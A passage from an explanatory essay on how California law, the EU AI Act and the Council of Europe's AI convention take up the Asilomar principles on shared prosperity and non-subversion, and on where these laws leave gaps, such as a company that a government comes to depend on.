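California's law shows how narrow the surviving commitments can be. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition would not cover a system that made a single company indispensable to the state government, or one that put half the state's workers out of a job, since lost wages aren't property damage.

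None of these statutes requires an AI company to share its profits. California's law sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which could give universities and others access to expensive hardware, but building it depends on later funding. OpenAI's binding agreement with California's attorney general refers to benefiting all of humanity, but it covers only one company and sets no amount to be shared.

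Legislators may have had a good reason to leave prosperity out of AI law. Governments already redistribute income through taxes and benefits, and they can tax a fortune made from AI like one made from oil, without a court having to work out which profits AI created. But little of that money crosses borders, so national taxes and benefits can't fulfill the clause's promise to all of humanity.

The non-subversion principle has gone further into law. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and classes AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, although the duties for that category don't apply yet. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is closer to the original clause. States that ratify it must take measures to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. They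 must also seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely.

These rules would cover only some of the cases that made the Asilomar clause difficult. A party that used AI to talk privately with ten million voters would probably come under the EU's high-risk rules, which require testing and human oversight but would not forbid the campaign. A government that replaced its officials with AI would face similar duties for uses such as policing and welfare. The convention could apply if the change removed a check on the government, but that same government would be responsible for taking the necessary measures.

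A company that gets its way because a government can't do without its services would be much harder to restrain by law. Competition law might apply if the company abused a dominant position, and a government could write protections into its contracts before it became dependent. But the EU Act and the state laws regulate what AI systems do and how developers manage their risks, and don't limit how much a government depends on one supplier.
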